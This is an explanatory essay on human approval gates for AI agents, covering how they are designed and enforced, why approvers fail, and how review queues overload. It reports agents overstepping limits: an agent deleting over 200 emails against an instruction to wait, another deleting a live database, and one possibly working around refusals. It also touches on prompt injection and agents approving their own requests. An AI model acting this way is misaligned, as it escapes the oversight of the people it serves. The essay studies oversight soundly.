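# Human approval gates for advanced AI: their limits, and the demands of explainability, measurability and reversibility

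## What an approval gate is and what it needs in order to work

An approval gate is a point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot proceed until a person has approved what it proposes. Companies place these gates before single actions by AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, for example by running commands or sending messages. They also place them before much larger decisions, such as releasing a new AI model. The person who decides is the approver, and what they are asked to approve is the proposal.

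Suppose a retailer's customer database has grown slow, and an employee asks an AI agent to clear out the old records. The agent looks through the database, writes a deletion command and stops before running it. The employee sees a message proposing to delete 40,000 customer records that are more than seven years old, and can answer yes or no. But the command selects records by the date each customer opened an account, so it would delete the retailer's most loyal customers along with people who left years ago.

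The gate in this case has four parts. The proposal is the deletion command and the records it would remove. The evidence shown is everything the employee can see before answering, which may be only the agent's one-line summary or may include the command, a sample of the records and a trace (a record of the agent's steps). The decision is the employee's yes or no. Enforcement is whatever keeps the command from running without a yes. In a sound design, the database rejects any deletion from the agent's account without a recorded approval. A weak design relies only on an instruction telling the agent to ask first, so an agent that fails to follow it can delete the records without approval.

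A gate on a model's release has the same parts on a larger scale. The model is the proposal, test results are the evidence, an executive or a committee decides, and the company enforces a refusal by keeping the model off its public servers.

### Watching, reviewing and setting limits

The retailer could protect its records in other ways. An employee could watch the deletion run and stop it if something looked wrong. Someone could read the log the next morning and restore any records that should have been kept. Or, without asking anyone to approve deletions, the database administrator could give the agent an account that cannot delete more than a hundred records at a time.

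*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides such safeguards into control and oversight. Control operates before or during the system's work and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or through policy and management, and often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. The gate and the fixed limit are therefore control, while the next morning's review is oversight. Watching with a stop button at hand combines the two, since the watching is oversight and the stop it triggers is control. The classification depends on what counts as part of the system. In the paper's example, an inspector who rejects faulty goods at the end of an automated production line oversees the line, but is one of its controls if the line is taken to include the inspector.

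Fixed limits cost less to run than gates and don't depend on a reviewer who can get tired. But Manheim and Homewood argue that a limit can replace human judgement only if its designers can specify in advance the situations it has to cover. Engineers do this for a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise. The retailer can easily forbid large deletions, but it would struggle to write a rule that identifies exactly which records nobody will miss, so it relies on a person's judgement for that. Later review is enough where people can find and correct mistakes at an acceptable cost. Banks, for example, catch some fraudulent payments only after the event and then reverse them. A retailer with a complete and tested backup might reasonably do without the gate.

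Other researchers use the word "oversight" more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that includes monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. This covers halting or overriding a single output before it does harm, which Manheim and Homewood would call control. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes several kinds of human involvement, including approval of an AI system's output, monitoring with the possibility of intervening, the stop button, and human examination after somebody contests a result. Because usage varies, a company that promises "human oversight" may mean an approval gate, or only that someone looks at the logs once a month.

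### Approval and veto

The gate's closest relative is the veto, under which the system goes ahead unless a person objects. An old scale from engineering helps to keep them apart. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and described ten levels of automation. In the short version that later researchers usually reproduce, the human does everything at level 1 and the computer decides everything at level 10. The levels that bear on approval lie in the middle:

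- At level 4, the computer suggests one course of action.
- At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves.
- At level 6, it allows the human a limited time to veto the action, and then acts.
- At level 7, it acts and then informs the human.

An approval gate sits at level 5, where the system waits for a person's approval before acting. At level 6, the system goes ahead if nobody answers, so if it asks to delete customer records while the employee is at lunch, the records are deleted. Level 6 is attractive because it avoids the wait, but every unread message then has the same effect as approval.

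Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argued that the short version of the table had lost important detail from the three-page original. At the original level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", whereas in the short version it allows the human a restricted time. More importantly, the title of Sheridan and Verplank's table limited the levels to "a single elemental decisive step", and an agent's job may consist of hundreds of steps. The retailer's agent might work at level 10 when it reads tables, telling no one, and at level 5 when it deletes, asking first, so a single level for the whole agent would mean little.

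Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels run in order from less machine power to more. Even a computer that only gathers the options may determine the decision by choosing which ones to present, if the human has no other way of knowing what they are. The same problem arises at an approval gate whenever the agent writes the summary that the approver relies on.

### From two keys to one click

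Institutions required a second person's consent for dangerous acts long before there were AI agents. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction to units that handle nuclear weapons, sets out the "Two-Person Concept", which is meant to stop anyone acting alone from performing a wrong or unauthorized act on a weapon. Units must mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. In American missile silos, the hardware also enforces the rule. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that crews must turn two keys within a short interval, and that the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both.

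The rule requires two people to agree to turn the keys, but it does not extend to the top of the chain of command. A president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Gates in general protect the step they control but not the steps before it.

Banks apply a similar rule to money and call it the "four-eyes" principle. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework*, for example, requires banks to separate duties, cross-check work, put assets under dual control and use double signatures. In practice, one employee enters a payment and another must confirm it before the money moves. Similarly, some cloud computing services can now block sensitive operations, such as opening a store of backups, until a set number of designated people agree.

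At an approval gate for an AI agent, software takes the place of the employee who enters the payment, and a person still confirms. But that person tends to be less qualified and less independent. The US Air Force requires each member of a two-person team to hold a certificate of personal reliability, know the safety requirements of the task, be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and take immediate steps to stop one. The retailer's employee, by contrast, may never have written a database command and is also the person who wanted the records cleared.

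### Four conditions for an effective approver

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a general account of what such a person needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They use "oversight" in the broad sense, which includes approvers, and the database case shows how a gate fails when any one of these conditions is missing.

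Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The employee could correctly click no, but if the agent still has a password with full rights, it could delete the records through a different command. Gaube and colleagues describe the general danger as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it.

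Even with a working button, the employee needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible answer would bring about. From the one-line summary, the employee cannot tell that "seven years old" refers to when the account was opened, so an attentive and well-meaning person would probably say yes. If the summary had also included the number of affected customers who bought something this year, the employee might have refused.

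Now suppose the figure is on the screen, but this is the sixtieth request of the afternoon and the employee clicks yes without reading it. The employee lacks self-control, the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, intoxication, and work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, as might happen to someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Habituation, the loss of attention to a repeated request that is nearly always harmless, also undermines self-control.

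Finally, the approver has to want to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other people's interests. An employee who must cut storage costs by Friday may read and understand the figure and still approve the deletion. Ill will is the extreme case. The employee might welcome the loss of records that document a fraud. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist official who could use a supervisory role in university admissions to push applicants of color down the ranking. Paperwork can also distort intentions, since some approvers may let a doubtful proposal pass if they have to file a report each time they overrule the system.

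Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. So an employee whose button doesn't work or whose summary is misleading is not morally responsible for the lost customers, even if the log lists that employee's name beside the decision. Legal responsibility is a separate question, and they caution against treating their definition as a blueprint for the law.

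Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that their account is limited. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, use terms such as "sufficient" and "fitting" that are vague on purpose, and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out why a gate fails than how often it fails. An approver may meet all four to a reasonable degree and still let some harmful proposals through.

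### Four outcomes of a decision

Estimating how often a gate fails requires counting four kinds of outcome, because a proposal is either harmful or harmless and the approver either approves or refuses it. The table shows invented numbers for 1,000 deletion requests, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Approver says yes | Approver says no |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful proposal** | Miss (2) | Catch (8) |
| **Harmless proposal** | Correct approval (940) | False alarm (50) |

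A miss is a harmful proposal that the approver lets through. A false alarm is a harmless proposal that the approver refuses or needlessly stops. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses, in this case 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are harmful, in this case 10 out of 1,000, or 1 percent. Together they determine how much harm gets past the gate:

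misses = number of proposals × base rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the figures above, that is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 2.

A low base rate makes good approvers look worse than they are. The approver in the table refused 58 requests and was right about only 8, roughly one in seven, so colleagues may well come to see the refusals as a nuisance. Overall accuracy is also misleading. This approver decided 94.8 percent of the 1,000 cases correctly. Someone who approved every request without looking would have been right 99 percent of the time, but would have let through all 10 harmful requests.

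For this reason it makes sense to report the catch rate and the false alarms separately, and to weigh them by the harm each kind of error does. For the retailer, a false alarm means a short delay and some wasted disk space, while a miss could mean losing its best customers' records. Fifty needless refusals may be acceptable if the gate also prevents eight losses of that size. The same ratio would be hard to justify for a gate that reviews every routine email.

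## How a gate is designed: what stops, who decides and what a yes covers

A gate's designers decide whether it stops every routine email or only large deletions, who answers, how much a single yes allows and what happens if nobody responds. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person for approval while the agent is working.

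The table compares three of them. The entries for Claude Code and Devin, two agents that write software, come from that survey. The entry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, comes from its documentation page *Exec approvals* and assumes the owner has switched approvals on.

| Product | What triggers a request | What the person approves | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
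| Claude Code | In the default mode, a command to the operating system or a file edit | One command, or one edit with the changes marked | Yes, always allow, no |
| Devin | A finished plan, and later the finished code | The whole plan, then the whole set of changes | Approve, or return with comments |
| OpenClaw | A command that is not on the owner's list of allowed commands | One exact command | Allow once, allow always, deny |

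### What triggers the gate

The simplest trigger for an approval request is the type of action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission setting, and they found no way to turn the requests off or answer them in advance. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote web browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

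A different approach is to put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and ask for approval only when an action would reach outside it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works this way. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84 percent. But this only works if the sandbox has the right boundaries. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

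Many gates combine several triggers in tiers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Designers sort actions into these tiers by how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

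Users largely agree about where some of these lines should go. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents, then ran a broader survey of 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. For deleting files, 69.2 percent were less willing to say yes, and 23.4 percent said they would never allow it. For sensitive data, 61.7 percent said they would never allow access. These are self-reports from volunteers, so they may not match what people actually do.

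In the same survey, 67.3 percent of respondents were less likely to approve a request that did not fit the task they had given the agent. Tiers can't fully account for this, because a list can flag deletions but can't easily separate those related to the user's request from those that aren't.

A trigger can also fail, and then the approver never sees the harmful action. The catch rate therefore overstates what the whole gate achieves:

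share of harmful actions stopped = share that triggers the gate × catch rate

If the trigger catches 90 percent of harmful actions and the approver refuses 80 percent of those, the gate stops 72 percent of harmful actions. Triggers that check only a command's name are especially easy to get around, even by accident. An owner who adds the programming language Python to the list of allowed programs has in effect allowed any code written in Python. OpenClaw has an optional strict setting that requires approval for code typed directly into a command, even when the program that runs it is on the list.

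### How much to approve at once, and when to ask

A request can cover a single command, a batch of similar actions or an entire plan. Small requests let the approver see exactly what will run, but there are more of them to review. Wang and colleagues note that asking Claude Code to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens. Small requests can also make it hard to see their combined effect. An agent that deletes 90 customer records at a time, with approval each time, could empty a retailer's database without ever making a large request.

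Approving a plan avoids both problems, but the reviewer has to decide before the details exist. The retailer's employee might approve a plan to "remove customers inactive for seven years" and never see that the resulting command selects customers by the date each account was opened. Devin's second checkpoint, on the finished code, gives the reviewer a chance to catch this kind of mistake.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out mathematically how often an agent should stop during a long task. They began by watching eight people use existing agents. When the result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the record to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from there. Frequent checks take time, but a late check means more steps to search and redo. For each possible position of the next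 check, the model adds up three quantities:

expected time = time to check
\+ chance that every step so far is right × time to finish from there
\+ chance of an error × time to find it, fix it, redo the work and finish

The model calculates the last line separately for each step where the first error could have occurred, and it assumes that one error spoils all later steps. It starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backward to find the check positions that minimize total time.

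The case for interrupting depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In one task, filling an online shopping cart, the researchers assumed eight steps with an 87.5 percent chance of success at each, which gives about a 34 percent chance (0.875⁸) of completing all eight without an error. With 99 percent accuracy per step, that chance would be about 92 percent, and there would be much less reason to interrupt.

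To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 participants supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking video game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a single check at the end. Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54 percent, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 participants (81 percent) preferred them. Nearly all of the reduction came from tasks with an early error, which took about 29 percent less time. When the error came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer.

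These results support checking any long task early, but they are a poor guide to dangerous actions. The model measures only time and assumes that the agent can fix any error by redoing the work, which is not true of deleting a database that has no backup. It also assumes that a person who checks will recognize an error, but participants in the preliminary study missed one in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

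### Who approves

In most of these products, the person who gave the agent its task also approves its actions. That person knows best what the task was meant to achieve, but also wants it finished. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that three hours before a deadline they would not read anything, and would just test the result and ship it. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushed. These are individual accounts, and the study did not compare such users with independent approvers. Still, banks separate the person who enters a payment from the person who confirms it for much the same reason.

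A designer can divide the decision in a similar way. The user confirms that an action fits the task, and someone responsible for whatever is at risk, such as the database administrator, approves the action itself. Getting both approvals takes longer, and the second person may know little about the task, so this makes most sense for rare and serious actions.

The software then has to establish who is answering. According to OpenClaw, its approvals are not a boundary between users, because it treats everyone with operator access as trusted. A company that wants two different people to agree would need to add that check itself. The company should also keep the approval channel out of the agent's reach, because an agent that controls a browser where the approver is logged in to the approval page may be able to approve its own request.

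### What happens if nobody answers

When a request needs an answer and no approval screen is available, OpenClaw refuses it by default. The owner can change this so that commands on the allowed list still run, or so that everything runs. Under the last setting, a lost connection counts as approval, which is the same weakness as in the veto described earlier.

If requests are refused by default, an agent that needs approval at two in the morning may do nothing until nine. Designers can reduce this idle time by passing the request to a deputy, or by letting the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It also helps to tell the agent that nobody answered, because that, unlike a refusal, may justify asking again. Sometimes waiting is more dangerous than acting without approval. A bank might let an agent freeze a suspicious payment if no one responds within a minute, because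 staff can release the payment later.

A safe default for unanswered requests doesn't help if the gate is off. As recently as May 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running commands on the owner's machine without a prompt as the default, unless the owner tightened the settings.

### What a yes covers

After an agent proposes an action, it may revise the command, or another program may alter it, before the command runs. If the gate records only that "the deletion" was approved, the changed version will run even though nobody approved it. An approval therefore has to identify the exact action and lapse if that action changes.

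Software can use a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the full text of an action, to check that the action is the one that was approved. The small software library ai-tool-guard calculates the fingerprint from the name of the tool and all the values the agent passes to it, according to its documentation, *Approval workflows*. Changing any of these, such as the number of years in a deletion request, produces a different fingerprint, so the software can detect that the approval no longer matches.

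A command to run a script called "cleanup" can do something different if someone edits the script, even though the text of the command stays the same. OpenClaw therefore tries to tie the approval to the script file as well, and refuses to run the command if the file has changed. It also refuses if it can't identify exactly one file to check. The documentation calls this a best effort, since a program can load other files that the check does not cover.

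Data can change too. Suppose that on Friday the retailer's employee approves deleting accounts more than seven years old, and the command runs on Monday. It will also delete accounts that passed the seven-year mark over the weekend. Tying the approval to a fixed list of records would prevent this, as would having it expire on Friday evening.

The "always allow" button has the opposite problem, because it extends a yes to actions the approver has not seen. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep. In most products, permissions grow with each click, and they found that only two of the 21 had any way to reduce them. NVIDIA limits this growth in its NemoClaw software by ending an approved network connection when the sandbox stops, unless the operator edits the permanent policy. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating a long run of approvals as a sign of what someone wants, since people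 may be clicking yes because they are tired or facing a deadline.

Even a narrow permission may allow more than the user had in mind. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed other projects too. Its permissions allowed those changes, but the interviewee had not wanted them.

### What a refusal rules out

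Another interviewee was using Codex to debug a program and refused several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on working, and the interviewee felt that it had found a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues point out that this need not mean the agent broke any rule. Developers design agents to try another approach when one is blocked, and often that is what the user wants. An agent that isn't allowed to open a file of customer data, for example, might solve the problem just as well with invented data. But the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limit they had meant to set.

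A plain no can mean "do not read my password file" or "do not do anything that requires my password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say which they mean. At the retailer, an employee who refuses the deletion command may object to how it selects records and would then welcome a corrected command. But if the employee wants to keep all the records, moving them to a file that expires in 30 days would be just as wrong as deleting them.

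The narrow refusal is easy to enforce because the gate only has to block one command. OpenClaw does this and then tells the agent that the command did not run. To enforce the broad refusal, the software would have to recognize every other route to the same result, which is rarely possible. Withdrawing the access that all those routes need is more reliable. For example, the customer database could be made read-only for the rest of the task.

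Some products let the approver change an action as well as approve or reject it. Wang and colleagues describe how an approver using LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can correct the details of an action and approve the corrected version. An employee who spots the wrong date column could fix it before approving.

### Why enforcement must lie outside the model

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her main email inbox after it had performed well for weeks on a less important one. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), and she had to run to her computer to stop it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the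 keys to her emails* reports that she later called it a "rookie mistake".

Dataconomy reports that the size of the inbox triggered a technical process that removed Yue's instruction. The agent had behaved well for weeks on the smaller inbox, but that had not tested for this. The instruction was only text for the model to follow, and once it was gone, nothing else kept the agent from the emails. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) concludes from the incident that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary, and that a person who steps in after the agent has started may be too late.

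An instruction can also fail while it is still in place, because the model misreads it or because an attacker hides a contrary instruction in an email or web page that the agent reads. Models do follow most instructions, so Wang and colleagues overstate the problem when they say that relying on the model to follow a written policy is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". But a gate has to work in the cases where the model doesn't follow its instructions.

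A separate program between the agent and its tools can enforce the rules. Yan built one that receives each of the agent's requests to use a tool and either forwards it, asks the user or blocks it. When several rules apply, the program follows the strictest. When no rule applies or it is unsure how to classify a tool, it asks the user. Such a program can control only the requests that pass through it. If the agent also has the database password, it can connect to the database directly, so the most dependable place for a limit is often the database or email service itself. Yue's emails would have been safer if her email service had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them.

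### A gate for the customer database

The retailer from the earlier example could build its gate by giving the agent an account that can read the database freely but cannot change or delete anything. To propose a deletion, the agent submits a list of customer records to a separate program that has permission to delete. The trigger is simple because every deletion has to go through that program. Nobody can approve the removal of an entire table through the gate.

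The employee who gave the agent the task checks the selection rule before the agent draws up the list, which gives the employee a chance to notice that the rule uses the wrong date. Early checks of this kind saved the most time in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. Final approval covers the complete list, and the program adds up all deletions in the same week so that the agent can't split one large request into many small ones.

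The database administrator gives the final approval, using a company login that the agent can't access. The program rejects an approval from the employee who asked for the work. If the administrator doesn't answer within one working day, the request expires and the records stay, which uses only a little of the retailer's disk space.

An approval allows the program to delete the listed records once, before the end of the day. Just before deleting them, the program checks that the list matches its fingerprint and that none of the customers has bought anything since the approval. If either check fails, the approval lapses and the agent has to submit a new list. The administrator can refuse in two ways. "Wrong records" returns the list to the agent with a reason, while "no deletion" closes the task and stops the program from accepting further lists for it. Because the agent's account is read-only,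 both refusals work even if the agent doesn't cooperate.

The design still relies on the administrator to look closely at each list. That is realistic for one list a month, but much less so if every department has an agent that sends several lists a day.

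## When proposals arrive faster than people can judge them

Whether approvers can keep up depends on three numbers. If λ proposals arrive each hour, a careful review takes t minutes, and c approvers share the work, then

load = λt / (60c)

The load is the review time that an hour's proposals need, divided by the time the approvers have in that hour. Above a load of 1, the queue grows without end. The same happens at exactly 1 unless arrivals and review times are perfectly regular. Even below 1, some proposals have to wait, because they come in bursts and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest textbook model, with one approver and random arrivals and review times, the average wait before a review starts is t × load / (1 − load), where t is the average review time. If reviews average five minutes, the average wait is 5 minutes at a load of 0.5, 45 minutes at 0.9 and more than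 eight hours at 0.99.

Suppose a company runs 500 agents, and each makes four proposals an hour that need approval. If each of these 2,000 hourly proposals takes five minutes to review, the company needs at least 167 approvers working without breaks, or 209 if they are to spend no more than 80% of their time reviewing.

With ten approvers the load is almost 17, meaning that proposals arrive almost 17 times as fast as the approvers can review them carefully. They could spend 18 seconds on each proposal, or carefully review 120 an hour between them, which is 6 percent of the total and less if anyone takes a break. If the other proposals waited, about 15,000 would be in the queue after one eight-hour day, and clearing them would take the approvers more than three working weeks even if no new ones arrived.

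### Longer waits

Letting the queue grow is the safest response, since nothing runs without a review. But agents sit idle, and proposals go out of date. If an approval lapses whenever the underlying data changes, the agent has to resubmit the proposal, which lengthens the queue.

Scientists already have such queues, although no formal gate creates them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent checking AI output. Leaving a hypothesis untested does no harm in itself, but it may delay a useful treatment.

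Delay is riskier in software security. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software. For open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, the models' findings usually pass through a gate. One of six outside security firms checks that a proposed flaw is real before a report goes to the maintainers, the programmers who look after the software.

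In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws and about 6,000 reviews. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 candidates, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376, and it called human review "the rate limiting step". On these rounded figures, the models added nearly 9,000 candidates in under four weeks while people reviewed roughly 400. If every candidate were to get a review, the load, meaning the ratio of new candidates to reviews, would be around 20.

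The flaws that pass this gate then join a second queue, because maintainers have to judge each report and write a fix. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger listed as fixed, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

The first figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic also counts fixes by maintainers who never answered the report, which brings the total to 629. Cornelißen adds that VulnCheck itself sells vulnerability data. But even 629 is only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some of the rest may be mistaken reports, and patches take time in any case, so overload does not explain the whole gap.

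The wait also wastes work. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the number of findings listed as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 between September 8 and November 2. VulnCheck says this is because the longer a finding sits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. An attacker could also find it first, although VulnCheck knows of only two such cases among the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic.

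### Less care

The ten approvers could instead keep up by spending 18 seconds on each proposal. The log would still record a person's approval for every action, so it would be hard for an outsider to tell that the reviews had become less careful.

Much older technology than AI agents has produced proposals faster than people could judge them. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. Software checked each claim against a list of tests and the illnesses they suited, and flagged mismatches for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so company doctors signed off on the denials. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds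 on each.

Together, those decisions took about 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient". So the doctors' speed was part of the design rather than the result of a careful review process becoming overloaded.

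Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system existed to speed up payment, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews came after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

The denials could still leave a patient with the bill. One man appealed the denial of a $350 blood test, and seven months after the test an independent doctor found it justified. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal, so most wrong denials would never have been discovered. The chair of a congressional committee later noted, ProPublica reported, that about 80 percent of appeals succeeded in another part of Cigna's business. Those appeals concerned requests to approve treatment in advance, and people may mostly appeal when they have a good case, so the figure is weak evidence of how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

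### Partial coverage

Another option is to review some proposals properly and let the rest through. If the ten approvers choose their 6 percent at random and refuse 80 percent of the harmful proposals they see, the gate stops 4.8 percent of all harmful proposals. They would do much better by reviewing the most dangerous proposals first, if there is a way to identify those with little effort.

The system that makes the proposals often ranks them too. Anthropic prioritizes flaws of high or critical severity, but Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude put 91.5 percent of findings in those two categories, while maintainers put 51.3 percent there. When nine in ten proposals count as urgent, the ranking does little to help approvers choose among them.

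### No gate

Finally, the company can remove the gate, for everyone or for some. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* offers maintainers an "optional fast track" in which they receive reports straight from the model, without prior human review. Through this and other direct reporting, 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2 reached maintainers without a check by the outside firms.

People still have to check the reports. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the reports they received from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. By contrast, the outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since curl is a single project and the firms'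 figure includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. In late October, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

Anthropic's choice is easier to defend than it may sound, because maintainers sign up for the scanner, Anthropic intends it for projects that can already keep up with verified reports, and a mistaken report does no damage until someone acts on it. An agent that deletes customer records without review has none of these protections.

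### The economic argument for skipping review

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use a theoretical model to argue that companies will increasingly find it profitable to use AI work that nobody has checked. The argument has four steps.

The first step is that automation gets cheaper. In the simplified version of the model, tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and the cost of having an agent do task i is

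cost to automate = i / K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the agent. As K grows, agents undercut human wages at more and more tasks. In software this premise looks sound. On CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, the share that models found rose from under 20 percent in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic. That measures ability and not price, but it shows how quickly work can come within an agent's reach. Progress is slower where the work is physical. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has been less help in the laboratory.

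The second step is that human checking doesn't get cheaper in the same way:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right, which may be milliseconds for a program error and years for an investment in a start-up. An experienced person can foresee some results without waiting. But experience takes years to build, and people who have it charge more, which can cancel out the value of the time they save. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because agents are taking over the junior work that used to provide it.

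This step is weakest if it is meant to apply everywhere. Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing in mathematics and the search for better programs, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. Catalini and colleagues count an automatic check, such as a software test, as part of the agent's work and not as verification. Verification in their model is therefore whatever checking still needs a person, so it remains expensive partly by definition, even if the amount of it shrinks. They accept that better tools can lower its cost by shortening the delay or making experts more effective.

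The formula also fits approval gates imperfectly. An approver decides before the result is known, so the decision itself takes a few minutes of reading, however long the result takes to appear. The delay still matters, because it may be years before anyone learns whether the approver was right.

In the third step, the two costs produce what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap:

measurability gap = share of tasks agents can do for less than a human wage − share people can afford to verify

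If agents can do 70 of 100 tasks cheaply, people can afford to verify 50, and 40 tasks are in both groups, the gap between automation and verification is 20 percentage points. But the dangerous tasks are the 30 that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify. The paper also makes this distinction, and notes that the gap can be negative when people can verify many tasks that agents can't yet do cheaply.

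The model implies that agents' share approaches 100 percent as computing power grows, while people's share depends on their experience and on spending on checking. The gap therefore widens if experience and spending stay flat or grow too slowly, so the prediction is as much about institutions as about technology. The search for software flaws fits the prediction so far, with the share of candidates that people had reviewed falling from about 21 percent in early October to 17 percent on November 2, but this is only one project over one month.

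The last step is that skipping review becomes "privately rational", meaning that it pays for the company even if it is bad for everyone together. To take invented figures, if an approver costs $60 an hour, a five-minute review costs $5. If 1 percent of proposals are harmful and reviewers catch 80 percent of those, stopping one harmful action takes 125 reviews and costs $625. If a harmful action does $1,000 of damage, $400 to the company and $600 to its customers, review is worth the cost to society but not to the company. A company that reviewed all 2,000 proposals an hour would pay $10,000 an hour more than a competitor that reviewed none, and might have to raise its prices or stop reviewing too.

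Muney told ProPublica that insurers don't want to spend more on reviewing a claim than it would cost to pay it. Signing denials in bulk removed most of Cigna's review costs, but patients who didn't appeal a mistaken denial had to pay the bill themselves.

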